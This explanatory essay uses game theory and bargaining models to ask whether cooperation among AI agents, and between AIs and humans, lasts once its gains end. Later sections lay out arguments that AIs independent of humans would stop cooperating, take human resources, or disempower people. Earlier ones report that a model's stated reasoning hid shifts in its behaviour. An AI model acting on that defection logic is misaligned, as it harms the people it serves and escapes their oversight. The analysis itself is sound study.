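# Whether cooperation among AI agents, and between AIs and humans, survives the end of its gains

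## How cooperation for gain works and how the gains can end

Much cooperation, such as trade between firms or alliances between states, happens because each party gets more than it would alone. That extra is the gain from cooperation, and it can run out, as when a contract reaches its last day or a common enemy surrenders. Whether the cooperation then stops as well is an old question in game theory and moral philosophy. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because AI agents (programs that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision) deal with each other and with people on behalf of owners whose interests differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such settings mixed-motive, meaning that the parties can gain together but each also has selfish reasons to spoil the arrangement. Making every agent faithful to its own user would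 not remove the difficulty, since the users want different things.

Suppose two AI agents trade for their owners, one buying computing time for a research firm and the other selling it for a data centre. Each morning the buyer releases a payment at the same moment as the seller releases a block of machine time, and neither can check the other's half until afterwards. This has gone well for a year, but the contract expires tomorrow, neither owner will renew it, and a lawsuit over one day's delivery would cost more than the delivery is worth. So tomorrow the buyer could keep its money and still receive the machine time, or the seller could take the money and supply machines that do not work. Until now, each had a reason to keep its side of the deal because the other would otherwise have stopped trading, but that reason no longer applies on the last day.

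AI agents already bargain for real people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's Claude model acted for 69 employees in an office marketplace and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without a human approving any of them. Each deal was a single sale, and the employees handed over the goods themselves. An ongoing contract adds the prospect of further deliveries, which can keep both sides honest.

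### One round and many

The last day of the contract has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version closer to trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Both gain if they swap, but each is better off keeping their own cap whether or not the other person hands theirs over.

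Suppose that the payoffs to an agent are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

The partner faces the same table with the roles reversed. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection wins in both cases, so the agent does not even need to guess what the partner will do. The partner can reason the same way, and the two end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The gains from cooperation are therefore 2 per round for each party. The temptation, meaning what an agent gains at once by defecting on a partner who cooperates, is 5 − 3, which also happens to be 2. (Many textbooks use the word for the whole payoff of 5.)

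This argument doesn't require the agents to be selfish, because the payoffs can stand for any goal, including the goals of an owner whom the agent serves with complete loyalty. The argument also holds if the parties move in turn. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn ripens second won't help today, because he expects no help tomorrow from a neighbour who will have nothing left to gain from him. As a result, both lose their harvests.

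In some joint ventures, cooperation can last to the very end. In a game called the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare instead, even on the last hunt of the season. The end of a relationship threatens cooperation when someone could gain by defecting on a willing partner, which is why the prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for it.

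Repeating the game changes the agents' incentives because each can now punish the other for defecting. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. In comments on a draft of their report, John Nash described a strategy now known as grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. He noted that when both players follow it, neither can do better by switching strategy, provided that the game has no fixed end.

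That result also depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Let β, the weight of the future, be how much the next round counts relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Impatience lowers β, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. An agent that values tomorrow's payoff at 0.95 of today's, and sees a 0.8 chance of trading again tomorrow, has β = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The algebra is the same whether β reflects impatience or the chance that the game ends, as Nash also pointed out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people are said to be more courteous in villages than in cities, and to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones, because they expect to meet the same people again.

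Now let an agent face a partner who plays grim trigger. If the agent always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, and the whole stream is worth

3 + 3β + 3β² + … = 3/(1 − β).

If it defects today, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + β + β² + … = 5 + β/(1 − β).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − β) ≥ 5 + β/(1 − β). Multiplying both sides by 1 − β gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4β, and so

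β ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At β = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but at β = 0.4 defection is worth more, at about 5.7 against 5. The threshold of β = 0.5 is not very demanding. For a perfectly patient agent, it means that each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, so on average only one more round lies ahead.

Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so a higher β is needed to keep an agent cooperating when its partner punishes less severely. Against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, the threshold rises to 2/3, because an agent can defect once and then restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round. A β above the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two agents that each expect the other to defect forever will both defect, however patient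 they are.

### Three ways the gains can end

The simplest ending is a known last date, as with the two traders. In the last round β is 0 and the game is a single prisoner's dilemma again. Between AIs, the date may be when a contract expires or when an owner will replace one agent with a newer model. *Diagon* (2026), an experimental market in which AI agents trade work with each other, removes three agents every three rounds in one condition to test whether the market still produces good work when agents cannot expect to stay long. Between an AI and humans, the date could be the announced retirement of a model or the last day of a project it works on. The humans also lose their reason to behave well on that day. Whether cooperation fails only in the last round or in earlier rounds too depends on backward induction, which means working out the best move in the last round first, then in the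 round before it, and so on to the start.

A slow decline in what the partner contributes works differently, since there may always be a next round, only a less valuable one. Suppose the partner's cooperation becomes worth x less to the agent, so that mutual cooperation gives the agent 3 − x and defecting on a cooperator gives it 5 − x, while the other two payoffs stay the same. The same derivation gives a threshold of 2/(4 − x). It starts at 0.5, rises to about 0.67 when x is 1, and reaches 1 when x is 2, where mutual cooperation gives the agent no more than mutual defection. An agent with β = 0.8 stops cooperating when x passes 1.5, although at that point mutual cooperation still gives it 1.5, against 1 from mutual defection. So cooperation breaks down while there are still gains, and sooner if the agent expects the decline to continue. Cooperation breaks down in a similar way when the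 payoffs hold steady but the chance of another round shrinks until β falls below the threshold.

The decline can be one-sided. If the partner still gets full value from the agent, the partner's threshold stays at 0.5, and it may be content with an arrangement that the agent is about to leave. Between AIs, this could happen when one owner upgrades an agent and the other does not. *Project Deal* suggests that the weaker side might find the change hard to see. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12, yet the people whom Haiku represented did not notice that they were doing worse. This was a difference in bargaining skill, not a decline over time, and the weaker agents still found partners.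 Between an AI and humans, the decline would come as the AI learned to do for itself what people now do for it, such as running its hardware or checking its work, even though humans might be getting more out of the AI than ever.

In the remaining case, the parties reach their shared goal or beat the rival they both feared. Two bidding agents may pool their information against a third bidder, who then withdraws. A human team and an AI system may work together to contain a hostile AI, and succeed. The end need not have a fixed date, and β can stay high until shortly before it, then drop suddenly to 0. Cooperating well also brings the end closer, which gives an ally worried about what comes next some reason to delay. The former allies may do worse than stop cooperating, because with the rival gone, they may be the main obstacles to each other's plans.

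### Two reasons to cooperate

The arithmetic so far concerns instrumental cooperation, which an agent chooses only for later benefits to itself. Non-instrumental cooperation continues when the agent expects no later benefit from it. An agent might cooperate this way because, for example, it cares how its partner fares, follows a rule, or treats a promise as binding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes testing agents for such properties, including whether an agent keeps its commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off. It also distinguishes an agent that obeys norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them from one that obeys without weighing those consequences.

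While the gains last, the two kinds are very hard to tell apart from the outside. One seller of machine time might deliver in order to be paid again tomorrow, while another delivers because it agreed to. As long as β is well above 0.5, both deliver every morning. A buyer who starts out thinking the two types equally likely should still think so after 364 good deliveries, because both types would have produced the same record. The 365th delivery is the informative one, because no future payment depends on it. Scientific American's *The Evolutionary Origins of Friendship* makes a similar point about friends, that severe downturns reveal who will help when things go wrong in a way that flush times do not.

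Experimenters can also remove the later benefit on purpose instead of waiting for a real ending. Perrault and Wilder (2026) did this with three language models in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. The prompt described a platform on which many model instances earn credits, pay 10 credits of upkeep each round, and shut down permanently if their balance falls below zero. The model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and another instance. In the baseline version, the other instance would never learn of the choice. In another version, future partners would see a record of the model's decisions, so generosity could build a reputation. An instrumental cooperator has reason to be more generous in the public version, whereas concern for the other instance should count equally in both.

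The models differed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every other instance as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown to keep the other running, and changed little when its choices became public. Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to non-instrumental motives. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 gave equal weight to the credits of an instance described as its own continuation, but treated less similar instances worse, and became more generous with credits and pleasant tasks when it could earn a reputation. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture. Reading the models' stated reasons would not have been enough to discover this, since several of Sol's shifts in behaviour were almost absent from the summaries of its reasoning.

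These findings are better evidence for the method than for any fixed character in the models. When the prompt announced a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, Sol became far less generous and Fable began to favour its own copies. Perrault and Wilder stress that a change of framing can alter such behaviour dramatically. Good conduct at the end can also have causes other than good motives. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that an agent may cooperate because it is a poor strategist, or because its training data contained the classic games. An agent that doesn't realise it is in the last round will behave exactly like one that knows this and cooperates anyway. Final-round behaviour therefore separates the two motives only if the agent understands its situation and believes what it has been told about it.

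There are six competing views of what capable agents will do when the gains from cooperation end. The first, from the theory of repeated games, is that self-interested agents stop cooperating when no future gain remains. The second, from bargaining theory, is that AIs will stop cooperating with humans they do not need. The third, from economics and law, is that trade and legal institutions will keep humans and AIs useful to each other. The fourth, from coalition theory, is that a balance of power can hold an alliance together after its original purpose is gone. The fifth is that commitments made while both sides still gain will bind the agents afterwards. The sixth, from moral philosophy, is that agents can go on cooperating even when they have nothing more to gain.

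## The view that self-interested agents stop cooperating when no future gain remains

The theory of repeated games predicts that an agent that cooperates only for later benefits will defect once no benefits remain. Because it can see that point coming, it will often defect long before then. Patience and intelligence do not weaken this prediction. The argument is strongest for agents that look far ahead and know that their partners do too, which is one reason to take it seriously for AI.

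### A known last round

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma ten times with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other gets 0), and both know that the tenth round is the last. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses matches of this length and these payoffs with language models, so experimenters can test the result.

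Backward induction starts from round ten. No later round depends on it, so both agents defect and get 1. In round nine, an agent might hope to earn its partner's cooperation in round ten by cooperating now, but the partner will defect then in any case. Each agent's total for the last two rounds is therefore its payoff in round nine plus 1:

| | Partner cooperates in round nine | Partner defects in round nine |
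|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates in round nine** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Agent defects in round nine** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Adding 1 to every cell doesn't change the differences between the rows, so both agents defect in round nine too. The same is true of every earlier round, where the amount added to each cell rises from 2 in round eight to 9 in round one. Each agent finishes with 10 points, but would have had 30 if both had cooperated throughout. Over a thousand rounds, each would get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

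Trying to write a better plan leads to the same result. Suppose both agents play grim trigger. Each expects 30, but can get 32 by defecting in round ten, when the other can no longer punish it. If both do that, each expects 28, but can get 30 by defecting in round nine instead. At every step, defecting one round before the partner gains an agent 2, so no plan that includes cooperation is stable.

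The conclusion that neither agent ever cooperates holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. It therefore doesn't require an agent to keep believing that its partner will reason perfectly in round ten after the partner has cooperated in round one, which the theory rules out. Suppose there were a last round in which either agent would ever cooperate. By defecting in that round, the agent would gain at once and lose nothing later, because it was going to get 1 a round from then on anyway and can always secure 1 by defecting. So no such round can exist. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, call this result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least part of the game. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners'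 Dilemma*, the result holds even if the players can coordinate their moves through a shared random signal.

A good reputation with other partners does not sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if all interactions end at a known time. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game in which no two agents meet more than once, and in each meeting one agent can accept a loss to give the other a larger gain. The victim of a defection can never retaliate, but later partners can refuse to help an agent with a bad record. If the game has no last round and everyone sees every action, cooperation can last when the weight agents give to the future is at least the loss divided by the gain. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the last round is known, self-interested agents defect in every round, even when everyone sees every action.

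The AI seller therefore still has something to lose if only its contract with the AI buyer is ending and other customers will see its record, but not if its owner is closing the whole business. A model with a published retirement date is like the seller whose business is closing if it cooperates with its users only for what it can get before that date.

### Gains that shrink without a last round

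Gains can also fade in a relationship that never has to end. Suppose that in each round each agent can give up 2 to provide help worth 4 to the other. If both help, each gains 2. The temptation, here the amount an agent keeps by not helping, is also 2, and cooperation can last if β is at least 0.5, as before. Now let the help lose value, so that the mutual gain falls by 10% a round while the helper still gives up 2, and let β be 0.9. The gain in round t, counting from round 0, is 2 × 0.9ᵗ.

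An agent that defects saves 2 now and loses all later gains, if its partner never helps again. Where g is the gain in the current round, those later gains are worth

0.81g + 0.81²g + 0.81³g + … = g × 0.81/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.26g.

Each 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9, one factor for the weight of the future and one for the shrinkage. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as 4.26g is at least 2, so g must be at least 0.47.

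| Round | Gain this round | Value of later gains | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.53 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 5.03 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.97 | 2 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 1.95 | 2 |

From round 14 the later gains are too small to deter defection, although 23% of the original gain is left. An agent in round 13 can work out that cooperation will stop in the next round whatever it does now, so it has no future cooperation to protect and defects. The same reasoning applies in every earlier round, back to round 0, where the future gains looked more than four times as large as the temptation to defect. A deal that gives one agent more than half of the joint gain might last a little longer. But from round 21 even the whole joint gain would be too small to deter an agent from defecting, so the induction can start there.

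The size of the victim's loss also matters. An agent that helps a defector here loses 2. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, it would lose only 1 compared with mutual defection, and its partner would gain more than that. Two agents could then keep taking turns exploiting each other even after mutual cooperation had become worthless, and this unusual form of cooperation need not unravel.

If the cost of helping also falls by 10% a round, the temptation in each round equals that round's gain, g, and the later gains, worth 4.26g, always exceed it. Because every payoff is 0.9 times the one before, the agents face the same choice as a pair with constant payoffs and an effective weight of the future of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is above the 0.5 that cooperation requires, so cooperation can last, though on an ever smaller scale. It could last even if the gain and the temptation both fell by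 as much as 44% a round.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the temptation to defect shrinks too. If it shrinks more slowly than the gain from cooperating, cooperation still breaks down, but later. With the temptation falling 5% a round and the gain 10%, later gains stop outweighing the temptation in round 27 instead of round 14, and cooperation unravels from there. The decline is less dangerous if it stops. If the gain levels off anywhere above 0.22, or 11% of its starting value, later gains outweigh a temptation of 2 indefinitely. An AI that needs people a little less each year, without limit, could therefore have reason to defect well before it can do without them, if what it could take from them keeps its value. Control of a data centre, for example, does not become less useful to an AI because it needs the operators' help less.

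The gain from defecting also determines whether cooperation can last when the payoffs stay constant and only the weight of the future, β, falls. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example with no last round, in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection is worth 0, and β declines towards one half without ever reaching it. If defecting on a cooperator is worth 5, cooperation requires a β of at least 0.6. Because β must eventually drop below that, the players defect from the start, however slowly it falls. If defecting on a cooperator is worth 4, cooperation requires a β of only 0.5 and can last.

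Agents that can choose how much to cooperate can reduce what they would gain by defecting if they cooperate less as the future loses weight. An agent usually loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from its selfishly best choice, while its partner benefits in proportion to the move. In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) study games in which β, the weight on the future, falls to zero, and work out how fast it can fall before all cooperation fails. In smooth games of this kind, cooperation can survive even if β halves every round. When agents have only two moves, as in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails however slowly β falls to zero.

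Economists have studied this problem in price cartels, where firms keep prices high but each could take its rivals' customers by undercutting them, at the risk of a price war. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, modelled a cartel over the business cycle. A firm gains most from undercutting in a boom, yet firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because a price war then costs them little in lost profits. At the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, because firms have less future profit to lose in a price war while the immediate temptation to undercut is the same.

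The ability to punish cheating can change the result. Fabra (2003) points out in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* that firms with little spare capacity cannot flood the market to punish a cheat during a boom. In a recession they have capacity to spare, so the threat of a price war is more serious. If capacity is tight enough, firms find it harder to collude in booms than in recessions.

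People do not always cooperate less when future gains shrink, even though the theory predicts they will. The experiment in *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets* gave some pairs of sellers a growing market and others the same market in reverse, and the sellers colluded significantly more when demand shrank. The experimenters suspect that the sellers did so because they expected profits to vanish rapidly. The result is evidence against the theory as a description of people, but weaker evidence about agents that calculate further ahead than the sellers did.

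### When the end is uncertain

Backward induction needs a round that both agents know to be the last. If every round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, no such round exists, and β never falls. However, an uncertain end date is not enough to prevent backward induction. If both traders know that their contract will end no later than round 100, they will defect in that round if they reach it, and the induction can start there.

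Each agent must also know enough about what the other knows. To defect in round nine of a ten-round game, an agent must expect its partner to defect in round ten. To defect in round eight, it must expect its partner to expect it to defect in round ten, and each earlier round adds another layer. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a way to remove those layers. In each pair, one player received the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. A player who sees 20 knows that the game lasts 20 or 25 rounds. Its partner has seen either 15 or 25, and so believes that the game lasts either 15 or 20 rounds, or else 25 or 30. Both know that the game will end, and both know that the other knows this, but they have no commonly known final round from which to begin the induction. Cooperation until the second-last round is then an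 equilibrium, although constant defection remains one too.

Neyman (1999) proves in *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known* that a tiny doubt somewhere in what two players know about each other's knowledge makes cooperation possible, even when both almost certainly know the exact number of rounds.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) studies partners who each know privately when they will leave, where the first departure ends the partnership. Suppose the buyer of machine time knows that tomorrow is its last day, and the seller does not. If the buyer defects today, the seller will not cooperate tomorrow, so the buyer cooperates today and waits until tomorrow to exploit the seller. If the two departure dates are independent, cooperation can last until the final round under the same condition on β that applies when neither partner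 knows its own date. If the partners are certain to leave on the same day, cooperation collapses from the start.

Most real cases lie between the two, because one event, such as the bankruptcy of a shared employer, may remove both partners. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, the simple strategy of cooperating until the partner defects or one's own last day arrives can work only if the chance of a shared last day is below one third. Salmi proves that a more complicated arrangement works unless a shared last day is certain, provided departures are rare. In this arrangement, the partners cooperate for a long time, then defect at random as their own last days approach.

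Public information about the end date removes this exception, but the better reasoning of more capable agents would not, since the players in these models already reason perfectly. A developer that announces a retirement date publicly gives its agents the common knowledge that backward induction needs, while telling each agent separately may not. Salmi suggests that organisations facing major changes should talk to their employees privately for the same reason. Two instances of one model that read the same contract share nearly everything they know. Neyman's result allows for cooperation even in that case, but it proves only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and the agents would still have to settle on it.

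### When the last round still has something at stake

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium when agents play it once. Other games have several, and agents can choose which one to play at the end based on how they behaved earlier. Suppose the two traders finish ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a single stag hunt, perhaps a joint sale of used equipment. Each gets 4 if both take part and 1 if neither does, and an agent that turns up alone gets 0. Each therefore does best by matching what it expects its partner to do. The traders agree to hold the sale only if nobody has defected. An agent that defects in round ten then gains 2 in that round but loses 3 from the sale, so cooperation can survive all ten rounds.

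Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that a long enough finitely repeated game has equilibria that give the players almost any average payoffs that leave each player no worse off than the others could force it to be. The theorem requires only weak conditions, mainly that each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game.

In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite stretch followed by an end-game, and ask whether the end-game contains a large enough threat. The threat can be small compared with the total at stake. They suggest that losing the gold watch some companies give at retirement might be enough. They also describe two partners who could each gain 3 by defecting. Each puts a small sum into a joint account, which grows to 8 by the end. Each then names a division of the money, and they receive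 it only if they name the same one. An even split is an equilibrium, and so is giving everything to one partner. A partner who defects can therefore be left with nothing instead of 4, a loss larger than the gain from defecting.

Capable agents could use all of this, because the theorem assumes full rationality. But they can also talk, which lets them renegotiate a punishment. If a trader defects in round ten, both traders lose 3 if they call off the joint sale, so they would do better to agree to hold it anyway. An agent that foresees such a deal has no reason to fear the punishment. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that, as such games grow longer, the payoffs that are safe from renegotiation narrow either to a single outcome or to a range in which neither player can gain without the other losing. Among agents that can bargain freely, a punishment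 is more credible if the punisher gains from it. The joint account is therefore less exposed to this problem, since a victim who is about to receive all 8 has no wish to renegotiate.

Cooperation may also change what agents want from the last round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, consider players who find defection less attractive the more they have cooperated. Late in the game, they may gain nothing by defecting, and the threat of losing that late cooperation can then deter defection in the first round. This depends on goals that change with experience, which a capable agent need not have.

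### When the partner might be a committed cooperator

Kreps and colleagues wanted to explain why people cooperate in games with a known end. Suppose a game lasts a hundred rounds, and the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller can only play tit for tat and a 90% chance that the seller is an ordinary maximiser. The buyer could cooperate until the seller defects, and then defect for good. Compared with mutual defection throughout, the buyer gains 2 a round against tit for tat, or 200 in all, and loses at most 1 against a maximiser. The expected gain is at least 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 1 = 19.1. Defecting from the first round would earn the buyer only 4 extra.

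A maximising seller benefits if the buyer believes it might be a tit-for-tat player. Its first unprovoked defection would prove that it is not, and backward induction would give both agents 1 a round from then on. So it imitates tit for tat until the end is near. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either agent defects has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that the seller certainly imitates tit for tat while more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if p is 10% and 602 if it is 1%. They stress that their bounds are loose, so the last phase may be much shorter, but the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round match if p is 10%.

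The pretence can continue even when the buyer knows that the seller is a maximiser, as long as the seller is not sure that the buyer knows. The seller then still has reason to keep up the act, and the buyer has reason to go along with it. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

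Only some doubts about a partner have this effect. Kreps and colleagues also consider a partner who might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other agent. If only one agent has that doubt about the other, both defect throughout. If both have it, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a small doubt of the right kind can sustain almost any outcome in a long game, good or bad. The reputation model therefore explains how cooperation could last in a game with a known end, but it doesn't show that it will.

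Benoît and Krishna prove that agents that ignore small gains can also cooperate up to a known end. For example, an agent content with 30 points when 32 are available will not defect in the last of ten rounds. But they note a weakness in this idea, which is that a loss that is small relative to the whole game can be large relative to what remains of it. Better reasoning would probably weaken this exception. Zhu and colleagues found that language models built for reasoning withheld cooperation when future rewards did not support it, whereas chat models often cooperated anyway.

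Better information removes an agent's doubt about whether its partner is purely self-interested more easily than better reasoning does. Two copies of one model have no such doubt to sustain cooperation if each knows that the other is a copy and a maximiser, and agents that could read each other's code might have none either. But an agent that deals with strangers has good reason for doubt as long as some of them really are committed cooperators. Perrault and Wilder's experiments suggest that some current models come close to being committed cooperators, at least under some prompts. A purely instrumental agent may then behave well for most of a long relationship because other agents cooperate for reasons of their own.

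## The view that AIs will stop cooperating with humans they do not need

Even if an AI's dealings with humans never reached a last round, the AI might stop needing what humans supply. Hume considered a similar gap in power in *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist them and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could have no property, because humans could take whatever they wanted.

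Hume believed that rules about property and promises exist because they are useful to the people who live under them. People who can hurt each other benefit from such rules, but a party with nothing to fear from the others gains nothing by accepting them. The commentary *Hume on Resentment* takes him to mean that true society exists only between rough equals, whose interests help determine its conventions.

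Hume's creatures could have been useful, since he described a relationship of command and "servile obedience" in which they might have worked hard for their masters. But they lacked leverage, the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to harm it. His historical example suggests that kindness is weak protection. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the peoples they called Indians tempted Europeans to imagine that the two groups had this kind of relationship, and to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

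Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect humans to end up worse off than Hume's creatures, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no use for them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that almost every problem has a more efficient solution than using humans. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied advice, it could design minds that differed more than people do and used less energy. Chess suits this argument because the AI needs only electricity and a computer from the physical world, though people still supply both.

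In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would extend to humans whatever rules they kept among themselves. They suggest that an AI could take human property without alarming other AIs, just as a man can take eggs from a hen in his barn without looking like a thief to other people.

Humans could lose their position without any AI deciding to abandon them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people to function. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms need people as staff and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. Once AI does the work, a state can live on taxes from AI profits and has little incentive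 to keep representing its citizens. A firm or government that keeps employing people will fall behind rivals that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for people, one worse than the other. In the milder one, people might stay rich, through shares or a basic income, but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still relied on human work, the pressure to replace people would presumably ease.

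### What a bargain guarantees

Repeated game theory predicts when a self-interested agent will defect, and bargaining theory predicts what terms it will offer. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to work out when humans would be better off than they were before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other.

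In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the remaining 1 − x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, humans could give up three quarters of the world's resources and be no worse off than before, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

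The AI's output depends on its capability κ, which is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources. If humans have enough to keep working, the AI produces κ(1 − x). If they do not, it produces only a fraction θ of that. The fraction θ is the AI's independence, which ranges from 0 if it can do nothing without humans to 1 if it does not need them.

Suppose the AI cares only about its own output. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce κθ. If it cooperates and gives humans a share x, it gets κ(1 − x), so it gains from cooperating only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans need a share above 0.25 to benefit, so a deal that benefits both sides exists only while θ is below 0.75. This assumes that a share of 0.25 is enough to keep humans productive. At θ = 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 0.4 of the resources to keep human help. At θ = 0.8, it would give up at most 0.2, which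 would leave humans with a payoff of 0.55, below the 0.63 they had before.

Capability (κ) cancels out of this condition because it raises the AI's output by the same factor with or without humans. A thousandfold increase in κ does not make exchange harder if the AI needs people as much as before. A higher s helps humans. If their resources became ten times as productive, they would need a share of only 0.1, and exchange could work until θ reached 0.9. But exchange can never work at θ = 1, because every unit that humans keep is then a loss to the AI.

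Even when a deal could benefit both sides, they may settle on one that leaves humans worse off than they were before AI. Nash proposed that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point, meaning what it gets if bargaining fails. If it does fail, humans might lose part of what they had before AI, either in a fight or because the AI takes land and energy. Mohseni calls the fraction they would lose δ.

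Let θ and δ both be 0.5. If bargaining fails, the AI produces half its full output and humans get half their old payoff, or 0.32. With equal bargaining power, Nash's rule gives humans a share of about 0.26 and a payoff of 0.65, slightly better than before AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it offers humans a share of about 0.095, just enough to match what they would get if bargaining failed. Both sides do at least as well as they would without an agreement, and the AI keeps about 90% of its full output. Yet humans are only half as well off as before AI, even though the AI would lose half its output without them. Much like Hume's creatures, they are useful but cannot hold out for better terms.

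A rise in the AI's bargaining power can therefore end an arrangement that is good for humans long before the AI's independence does. Mohseni computes one path on which κ, θ, δ and the AI's bargaining power all rise together and human resources are three times as productive as before AI. Exchange could in principle keep humans above their old payoff until θ reached 0.67, but on this path it stops doing so when θ is about 0.34.

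Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, because no AI would give up more for human help than that help is worth. Comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a less productive partner has something to trade, keeps θ below 1, but not necessarily below 0.75.

Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI's plans when bargaining fails. Let γ be that damage as a fraction of the AI's full output. An uncaring AI will then give humans a share of up to 1 − θ + γ, so at full independence γ must exceed 0.25. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, γ is 0.5 against an AI with κ = 10, which is enough, but only 0.05 against one with κ = 100. Threats therefore protect humans only if humans' ability to do damage grows about as fast as the AI's output. An AI restrained only by threats would also be better off without humans,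 so the relationship would no longer be mutualism.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

When humans have no leverage left, they stay above their old payoff only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this care by alignment, α, the weight the AI puts on the human payoff, with the remaining 1 − α on its own output. Cooperation that comes from this care is non-instrumental, since the AI expects nothing in return.

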